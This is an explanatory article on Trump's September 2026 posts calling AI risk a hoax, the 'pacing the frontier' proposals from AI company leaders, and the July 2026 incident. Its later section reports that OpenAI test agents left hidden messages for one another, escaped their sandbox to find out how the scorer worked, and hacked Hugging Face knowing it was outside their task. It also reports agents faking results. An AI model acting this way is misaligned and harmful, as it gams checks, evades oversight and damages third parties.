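# Trump's rejection of new AI regulation in September 2026 and the arguments over it

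## What Trump wrote on September 14, 2026

In a series of Truth Social posts on September 14, 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected calls for new rules on artificial intelligence. He wrote that fears of AI destroying humanity are a hoax, that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against the technology, and that the only protection it needs is a strong and smart president. He was answering Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had published an essay two days earlier calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had quickly endorsed it.

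### The setting

Trump began a second term in January 2025 and soon revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. (An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies.) Boak noted for the Associated Press in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) that more than 16 months passed before Trump issued a fuller order of his own, in June 2026. For most of the term, then, the administration held that companies should build AI quickly and the government should mostly not interfere.

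Trump's own media company owns Truth Social, and he uses it for many announcements that earlier presidents would have made in press releases. He had at least 10.8 million followers there as of 2025. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, has documented him announcing appointments, military actions and policies between memes and AI-generated pictures, so readers have to work out which posts are policy. His September 14 posts changed no law and ordered no agency to act. They matter as a signal of his opposition, because Congress will struggle to pass an AI law over the objections of a president who has called the main reason for it a hoax.

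Three terms come up often in the dispute. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A guardrail is any rule, test or control meant to keep AI from causing serious harm, whether it comes from a law, a company or an official's decision. A data center is a building full of computers that train and run AI models. Data centers use a lot of power, water and land, and people who live near proposed sites often fight them.

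That last point had become an election issue. Americans were due to vote in November 2026 in the midterms, the elections halfway through a president's term that decide who controls Congress, and The National's *'Let data reign'* (2026) described data centers as a defining issue for many voters. Boak also reported worries about job losses and AI's effect on children's education. Trump had already defended data centers on August 31, when he told Americans to embrace them or end up "backwards and poor" and promised that the buildings would make communities "successful and rich", a line that ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026) also carried. Boak's *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy* (2026) described Trump flooding social media with pictures of rising factories and sinking enemy fleets at a time when gasoline cost $4.15 a gallon and voters rated him poorly on the economy.

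In the week before the posts, Trump met Altman, one of the people he was about to attack, on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, according to a person who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The person stressed that Altman talks regularly with lawmakers of both parties. Nobody has reported what Trump and Altman discussed.

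### The remarks in Ireland

Trump's first response was milder and came in person. On Sunday, September 13, he was in Ireland for the Irish Open, a golf tournament at his own course in Doonbeg. During the visit, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings that AI was moving too fast with too little oversight. He also said he didn't want to give up America's lead over China.

Trump also acknowledged a need for some regulation, but didn't specify what the rules might be, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because acknowledging a need for "some" regulation without naming any commits him to very little. He had dropped the concession by the next morning.

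### The posts, in order

Trump published the earliest post with a firm time at about 9:58 am Eastern on Monday. Truth Social encodes the posting time in each post's identification number, so anyone with the link can work it out. Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026), published 22 minutes later, reproduced nearly all of the post. It is the densest of Trump's posts that day, and most of the later argument starts from it.

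Trump opened with the line that headline writers picked up, writing that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs "is a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country has "in spades". He claimed his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, citing Amodei, "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The administration and Amodei's company, Anthropic, had been in open conflict for months. Trump also wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He alleged a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers" that only China was happy about, and added the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He ended with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers".

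Two news agencies led with different claims from this post. Boak's report for the Associated Press led with Trump's claim that he was a sufficient guardrail. The Reuters story, which ran as KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, led with his claim that the United States already has the means to regulate and prosecute AI companies. Both readings are fair, since Trump wrote both things. Legal powers, unlike a president's intelligence, remain in place after he leaves office. If the existing powers are as large as Trump wrote, it is unclear why the president's personal qualities should be the *only* control that counts.

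Trump also treated two groups with different complaints as a single campaign when he wrote "AI and Data Centers". Amodei, Altman and Musk were talking about how fast companies should make their models more capable. The voters who turn up to oppose a data center are mostly worried about their electricity bills, water and land.

Trump wrote a separate post before 12:22 pm, when Boak's report quoted it, and possibly before the 9:58 post. In it he claimed that people worry about AI only because the United States is so far ahead of all its rivals, and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Building AI infrastructure has accounted for a large share of US growth in Trump's second term, as Boak pointed out, and the administration is counting on AI for future productivity gains. But Trump gave no reason in the post to think AI is safe, since neither its profitability nor one country's lead in it has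 any bearing on whether it might get out of control.

The longest post, at about 1:33 pm, introduced the word "hoax", which Trump applied to fears of an AI takeover, the end of humanity and "all other things bad". *'I am the Hoax Buster'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he compared these fears to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments. He asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but he did not indicate where Xi had said so. A Russian trade report with a fuller account of the post, *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (ServerNews, 2026), reports that he called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in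 history, ahead of oil, gold, diamonds and the internet.

This post is hard to reconcile with the morning's. If the danger is a hoax, the government has nothing to guard against, and stopping Anthropic from doing "potentially bad" things was unnecessary. The posts are consistent if Trump believes that ordinary misconduct by AI companies is a real danger that a firm president can handle, while the danger of human extinction is made up. That view is coherent, and plenty of people hold it. But Trump didn't draw the distinction himself, and the phrase "all other things bad" counts against that reading.

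In the long post, Trump also wrote that Google wants to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because getting permits in the United States is too difficult, that he was "not happy about this", and that he wanted the company to change its mind. Google had announced the week before that it would invest €13 billion in four data center sites in Finland, so "massive" is reasonable, though the "Plant" is four sites. As Stan observed, Trump cited no statement by Google to support what he wrote about permits. His guess isn't absurd, given how many American communities now resist data centers, but companies also choose sites for power prices, climate and closeness to customers. The Finnish news agency STT, whose story ran in a northern newspaper as Kaleva's *Trump* (2026) at 2:37 pm Eastern, treated the post as a surprising turn for the planned sites.

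Trump published the last three posts in less than 20 minutes. One of them dates to about 4:53 pm, and all three were up by 5:22 pm, when Raw Story published *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). In the first, Trump called AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted that the public would soon learn they were working for people who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind". He had claimed in the morning post only that China benefited from the campaign against AI, but now he claimed that somebody was directing the critics. He hinted at evidence to come but offered none.

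In his next post, Trump wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster". The hoax, he wrote, was that AI would consume and destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He called it wilder than the Russia investigation or "the Global Warming Scam". This was a caricature of what Amodei had written. Amodei's central fear was that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, and his essay doesn't mention marching robots.

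The final post repeated the hoax claim and the list of comparisons, then turned to the election. "These are all Radical Left Dumocrats, who never give up, but seldom win," Trump wrote, and he hoped that "the Voters have seen the light!" This is an odd description of the people he was answering, since Musk spent heavily to get Trump elected in 2024 and Altman had just been at a Republican convention. It makes more sense as a message for November, when Republican candidates would have to defend data centers that many of their own voters dislike.

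Trump wrote at least six posts about AI that day, and probably seven. News outlets quoted six, which is also the number usually given: the two from before 12:22 pm, the long one, and the three from the late afternoon. *Trump's Denounces AI "Hoax" on Truth Social* (Sellers, 2026), by a newsletter writer who follows Trump's account closely, contains seven screenshots of AI posts in sequence, covering about 12 hours, but one long post might have filled two of them.

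### The call to Jensen Huang

Trump made the same case by phone that day. He called Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the company whose chips run most advanced AI, while Huang was being interviewed by the *All-In Podcast* on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker for the crowd. Trump told him "The robots will not be taking over" and "The whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026). That report went online at 4:52 pm Eastern, about when the final burst of posts began, so the robots in the "Hoax Buster" post may well have come from the call.

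On the phone Trump was a little more careful about who stood behind the warnings than he was in his posts, which contain no similar hedge. He said the resistance to AI was "just playing right into the hands of a lot of people", who could be "political people" or China. He also complained about states that refuse permits for data centers, and called the technology "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

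Huang agreed with the president and said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue. News reports rightly counted him as an ally, but his remarks from the same stage left more room for the other side than Trump's did. Huang dismissed predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science" and thought the panic had set up a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He also praised Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger, for "great courage", and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He added that AI companies should pause or slow their work "if they feel that their company is out of control", a statement that Amodei could also have endorsed and that has no equivalent in Trump's posts.

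Huang has a financial interest in this debate, because Nvidia has earned more than anyone else from the construction of data centers and would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed.

### The stock market

Share prices fell that Monday, though the fall may not be connected with the posts. The S&P 500 closed down 0.48 percent, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 0.29 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 0.56 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Nvidia lost 3.4 percent.

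The market reports gave other causes for the fall. Xinhua attributed it to the weekend's call for a slowdown, which threatened the spending that investors had been counting on, and to a 30-year Treasury yield of 5.38 percent, oil above $105 a barrel and a near-certain rise in interest rates that Wednesday. Venema (2026) gave much the same list in *Stocks Slip on AI Safety Worries, Rising Oil Prices*. The timing also fits these causes better. Prices dropped sharply early in the session and then recovered much of the loss, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). Trump's 9:58 post came about half an hour after the opening bell, and his last burst of posts came after the close.

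Trump's promise of no new rules may have helped the recovery, since chip investors would welcome it and the timing fits. But none of these reports attributes the recovery to him, and with oil, bonds and the Federal Reserve all moving prices that day, nobody could isolate the effect of a few posts. Half a percent is also an ordinary daily movement. The drop in Nvidia's shares is more informative, because it suggests that investors took the executives' proposal seriously enough to expect fewer chip orders.

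### What aides had reportedly advised

Another story circulating that morning claimed that White House staff were pressing Trump to do the opposite and announce AI rules in a prime-time television address. Its only source was a thread on X by the journalist David Shuster. Raw Story's *Trump secretly urged to hold primetime address on 'imminent threat to humanity'* (2026) repeated the claim at 9:18 am Eastern and acknowledged that no other outlet had confirmed it. About an hour later, the same site repeated it again, qualified only by the word "reportedly".

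Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), published three days after the posts, reported that senior administration officials had been meeting almost daily in recent months to work on possible guardrails. So some people around Trump were taking the problem seriously while he was calling it a hoax. That makes Shuster's account more believable but doesn't confirm it, since officials can draft guardrails without asking for a speech. The word "Leakers" appears in the 9:58 post, 40 minutes after the Raw Story article, but the timing could easily be coincidence because Trump has complained about leakers for years.

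### The separate claims

Trump ran his points together, and most of the replies to him did the same. They don't stand or fall together. Someone could believe that the danger is real and still think existing law is enough to deal with it, or think the danger exaggerated and still not want to rely on one person's judgment. Taken apart, and put a little more carefully than Trump put them, the claims are these:

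1. The idea that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity is a hoax, comparable to what Trump regards as earlier hoaxes against him.
2. People are conspiring against AI and data centers, some of them on behalf of interests hostile to the United States. The companies' own request for regulation is suspicious, because no industry asks for rules that could bankrupt it.
3. The federal government already has all the criminal and regulatory power over AI companies that it needs.
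4. A strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI requires, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic shows that this works.
5. The United States is winning a race that only one country can win, and whatever slows American AI helps China.
6. AI and data centers are the greatest source of economic growth in history, so holding them back would cost more than any benefit could justify.

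## What the AI company leaders had asked for

Trump was responding to a proposal to slow the improvement of frontier AI while companies kept building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should take longer over each gain in capability so that safety work can keep up, which he called pacing. He published the essay on Saturday, September 12, and by that evening the heads of three rival AI companies had publicly endorsed it. They didn't all want the same thing, though, and Amodei also wanted the government to permit something that current law might forbid.

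### The letter and the warnings

Amodei borrowed the phrase in his title from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies had published on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signers on its first day, all from companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number had passed 1,200 by the next afternoon. Amodei also signed the letter, so it wasn't a staff protest against management.

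The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The most obvious tool is a way to check that a rival has slowed down, since a company that slows down trusting a rival's promise to do the same loses out if the rival breaks it. OpenAI backed the letter in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, writing that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

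A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman, long a leading advocate of fast development, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said on a podcast, so that society has time to prepare for what the models can do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported both remarks.

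In the week before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quoted posts in which he accused them of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

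One of the people whose beliefs Coxon described, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile account that treats Anthropic's warnings as marketing, reports that he put his own estimate above 10 percent within ten years. The two statements don't quite match, because ten years from 2026 runs well past the end of the decade. But it's unusual for a senior employee to agree in public with someone who has just quit and called the company irresponsible.

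In the same week, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Senior people at both leading companies had therefore made the main point before Amodei published.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because AI systems were getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack, which he took as a preview of what more capable agents might do. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason.

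### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wrote that the steps needn't happen strictly in order and that some would be much harder than others. They also require different things from different people.

Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders, called **embedded evaluators**, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, as an example. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. They would check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether the models are aligned.

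The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. This would be a change from testing a model just before release, when the company has already spent the money and announced the launch, and its staff may have been using the model for months.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for a law or for its rivals. It asked the government for fairly narrow regulation that would require the other frontier companies to do the same.

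Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank to work alongside its employees. Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This seems right to me as a criticism of the voluntary version.

A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. A law requiring access would prevent that, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to act on what the evaluators found. Amodei argues for starting with evaluator access because a promise to slow down means little if nobody outside the company can verify it, and Karpf's objection doesn't refute this argument.

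**Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The main obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell. A pact between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to improve their products more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate on safety.

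AI companies have a reason to coordinate because each might prefer a slower race but refuse to slow down alone. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quoted a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. The article also argued that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages the companies from working together on safety, even where the legal risk is only perceived. The risk turned out to be real, since four consumers soon sued over the alleged slowdown pact, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

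A waiver would relax an existing rule for AI companies. In his posts, Trump treated the whole campaign as a demand for more regulation and didn't mention the waiver.

**Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Only governments can do this, and Amodei acknowledged that verifying compliance would be hard. He described several levels of agreement, the easiest of which would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would have each side test its models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.

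A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that a country could go from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" without losing much strategic advantage, and that this could make everyone a good deal safer. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because inspectors can't yet count software improvements the way they can count missiles.

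Amodei also set a limit on how far the democracies should slow down without such an agreement. He wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian countries, since a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). His plan therefore already accounted for a version of Trump's concern about China.

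### What the extra time is for

People have proposed slowing AI since at least 2023, but Amodei wrote that the idea made little sense then. Models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that are useful to study, and he thought even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

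If a year or two is enough, the American lead over China might just cover it, and companies in democracies could do much of the work by themselves. The AI Futures Project, which favors a much longer slowdown, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). It expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. Nobody knows how long alignment research will take, and Amodei's figure is a judgment by someone who runs an AI company. But the same uncertainty is a problem for anyone who is sure that no extra time is needed.

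### One new model under four policies

People on both sides of the dispute used "slow", "pause" and "regulate" interchangeably, though the three policies permit quite different things. Suppose a company wants to start training a new model in January and release it in June, and expects it to be much better than its current model at breaking into computer systems.

Under a pause, a company that planned to start training in January has to wait until a set period ends or somebody decides that certain conditions have been met, however careful the company is. It can normally go on selling its existing model. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal. The AI Futures Project also wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. Amodei ruled out a pause in September, writing that pacing "does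 not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Under licensing, the company needs a government agency's approval, as a drug company does before selling a new drug. The license might cover training, release or both. If it covers only release, the company could train a model in January and still be waiting in June for permission to release it, which the agency could refuse. An agency without the staff or expertise to judge the model could delay a harmless one for months, or approve a dangerous one because the paperwork was in order.

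Under liability, by contrast, a company can train and release a model whenever it likes. If criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital, the victims can sue, and a court may make the company pay. This gives the company a reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand the technology in advance. But liability deters less when the damage would be larger than everything the company owns, and Amodei was worried about damage of that kind.

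Under pacing, a company can begin training a model in January with evaluators on site. Suppose that in March they find the half-trained model attacking systems nobody asked it to attack. The company is then supposed to fix the problem and have the evaluators confirm the fix, which moves the release from June to perhaps October. If its rivals have accepted the same standards, they can't simply use those four months to overtake it. If the company releases the model in June anyway, the evaluators can report this, but nothing else has to happen under the voluntary version of the first step.

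These policies can be combined, because pacing is a result that a government could achieve through licenses or lawsuits. In June, Amodei had asked for something closer to licensing, with the government able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework that accompanied his proposals, would also have required developers to publish test results and regular risk reports, and to hire at least one independent evaluator. California and New York law already required some of this.

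Compared with those June proposals, the September essay looks more like an attempt to get something started before the rules arrive than a sudden demand for rules. Amodei had reason to expect a delay. In June's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He returned to legislation in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

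### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Musk was the first of the three to respond, quoting the essay on X about an hour after it appeared and writing "Dario is right". Berkowitz called this a shock because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. However, Musk had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, he then repeated his view that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons.

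Musk endorsed Amodei's position without qualification when he said "Dario is right," but he didn't commit his company, SpaceXAI, to anything. He didn't promise to admit evaluators or name a law he wanted, so it's hard to tell whether he was asking for everything Amodei wanted or for less.

At 12:30 pm Eastern on Saturday, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). This made OpenAI the second company to accept the first step, though no government required it.

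Altman differed from Amodei on how much of the rest depended on Washington. In a longer post late on Sunday night, he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. The post could be read as accepting a challenge from David Sacks, a former Trump official, who had dared OpenAI and Anthropic the night before to slow down without waiting for the government.

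Altman also wrote that older company policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models and barely covered their development. He said OpenAI already writes "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given purpose. In the invented case above, the company would have to write one before January. Writing a safety case is a useful discipline, but a company that approves its own can convince itself that a system is safe when it isn't, so the value of the document depends on letting the evaluators read it and object.

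There is some tension in Altman's position. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he had told Fortune the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and that he hinted at a coordinated plan. One company can slow down on its own without any antitrust problem, but a pact between several is what Amodei wanted the waiver for. Altman may have meant that the companies could agree on safety standards now and leave limits on speed until later. That would be easier to defend in court, but it would leave out the part of the plan that slows development.

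Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The week before, OpenAI had also delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic, meanwhile, kept preparing for its own public offering, which Karpf took as a sign that Amodei's concern had limits.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, replied at 7 pm that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that "the details need working through". His reply was the most guarded of the three, and he made no promises on Google's behalf.

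But Hassabis had already asked for more than Amodei in one respect. In July he had proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. He modeled it on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. If companies had to follow its decisions, such a body could come close to licensing. So Hassabis's caution in September probably reflects doubts about the details of Amodei's proposal rather than about outside oversight itself.

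*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who sided with Amodei. Microsoft's code of conduct followed on September 14, the day of Trump's posts. A company can put its own code into effect at once and rewrite it just as quickly.

The leaders agreed that capability was growing too fast for safety work to keep up, but it was unclear whether they agreed on much else. Berkowitz wanted to see whether they could agree on what "slow" and "oversight" meant, and whether they would then follow through.

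### "Oblivion and bankruptcy"

Trump's claim that regulation could drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" is wrong about what Amodei proposed. Hosting a few evaluators with desks and laptops costs a frontier company very little, and two companies had volunteered to do it. Agreed limits on speed would cost more, but the companies would keep training and selling models, and Amodei thought they could do so without giving up their commercial advantage.

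Anthropic was also not behaving as if it expected to go bankrupt. It was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and it had just had two profitable quarters in a row, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had even asked for lighter regulation in some areas, including faster approval of drugs that AI discovers.

Trump was partly right. Slower progress delays revenue, and companies that have spent heavily in the expectation of fast growth could be in trouble if it doesn't come. Altman accepted that putting safety first would have downsides but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Berkowitz described the choice as one between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches", which seems about right for the leading companies but probably understates the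 risk to weaker ones.

"Oblivion" would be a fairer word for what Sanders wanted, since a ban on the most advanced AI would take away the product these companies exist to build. Berkowitz suggested that the executives were accepting a milder crackdown to try to prevent one like that. If so, Trump was attacking the people who offered the industry a way to avoid the outcome he warned about.

Trump could not block everything the company leaders had asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI could admit evaluators without his consent, but he could refuse to make a rule requiring their competitors to do the same, grant a waiver letting the companies coordinate, or seek an agreement with China.

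## Whether the danger is a hoax

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so calling a warning a hoax accuses the people who give it of lying. A forecaster who sincerely predicts a blizzard that never comes has made a mistake. One who expects six inches of snow and announces two feet has exaggerated, but some snow is still coming. Only a forecaster who expects clear skies and predicts a blizzard has committed a hoax.

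Trump didn't call the danger a hoax at first. In Ireland he called the threats "things that won't happen", as IrishCentral reported in *Donald Trump dismisses rising AI threats* (2026). That was a forecast and didn't accuse anyone of lying. By Monday he was calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. This makes three claims: AI won't take over the world, it is unlikely to do other serious harm, and the people who warn about it don't believe what they say. Whether those people are sincere is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous, because someone can sincerely warn about a danger that isn't real or dishonestly warn about one that is.

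### The attack on Hugging Face

Much of the argument that September stemmed from an event in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents ran on a model called GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

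The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually ones that OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks. They found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group.

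From July 8, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the same service. They were looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, and guessed that Hugging Face might have some. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the company's systems using login credentials that people had left exposed online. About 700 agents took part, and Wijk and colleagues found that they did so despite recognizing the attack as unethical and outside their task.

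Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, and its staff used AI to analyze over 17,000 recorded actions. The safety filters on commercial models blocked the staff's requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's, so the staff ran a freely downloadable Chinese model on their own machines. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that an autonomous system had attacked it but didn't know whose system it was.

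OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. It had missed earlier chances. According to its own technical report, an alert on June 27 led staff to an earlier message board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity took the software service down completely. OpenAI fixed what it had found and resumed testing on July 7, a day before the agents got out.

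The damage was small compared with what the agents could reach. They ran code in 41 places in Hugging Face's data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or any software it shipped, but Dubach pointed out that they may still have had the access to do so.

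OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, and conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also wrote that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack as unsafe, a claim nobody outside the company has confirmed. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they did not set out to check OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from theirs.

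Some experts think "rogue AI" is the wrong description. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reported both views. They are right that the agents had no grand plan and were only trying to pass a test. But this isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI didn't ask for an attack on another company and didn't notice it for days. If training produces agents that do such things in pursuit of an ordinary goal, a careless company with stronger agents is a problem whether or not we call them "rogue".

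In another, earlier case, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems turned a nearly inactive German programmers' wiki into a meeting place and left about 18,000 posts, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count doesn't show how common the behavior is, because nobody knows how many millions of tasks went normally.

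### Whether other serious harm is likely

The best evidence on "all other things bad" concerns cyberattacks, and most of it goes against Trump, though some appeared after his posts. On December 1, the British government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy had stronger security than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack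 a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the July attack. Within five months, OpenAI had two models that could reliably do something Sol couldn't do at all. This supports Amodei's premise that capability was rising fast, though it doesn't prove his forecast.

The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Nobody was defending the network. The AI Security Institute had acknowledged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

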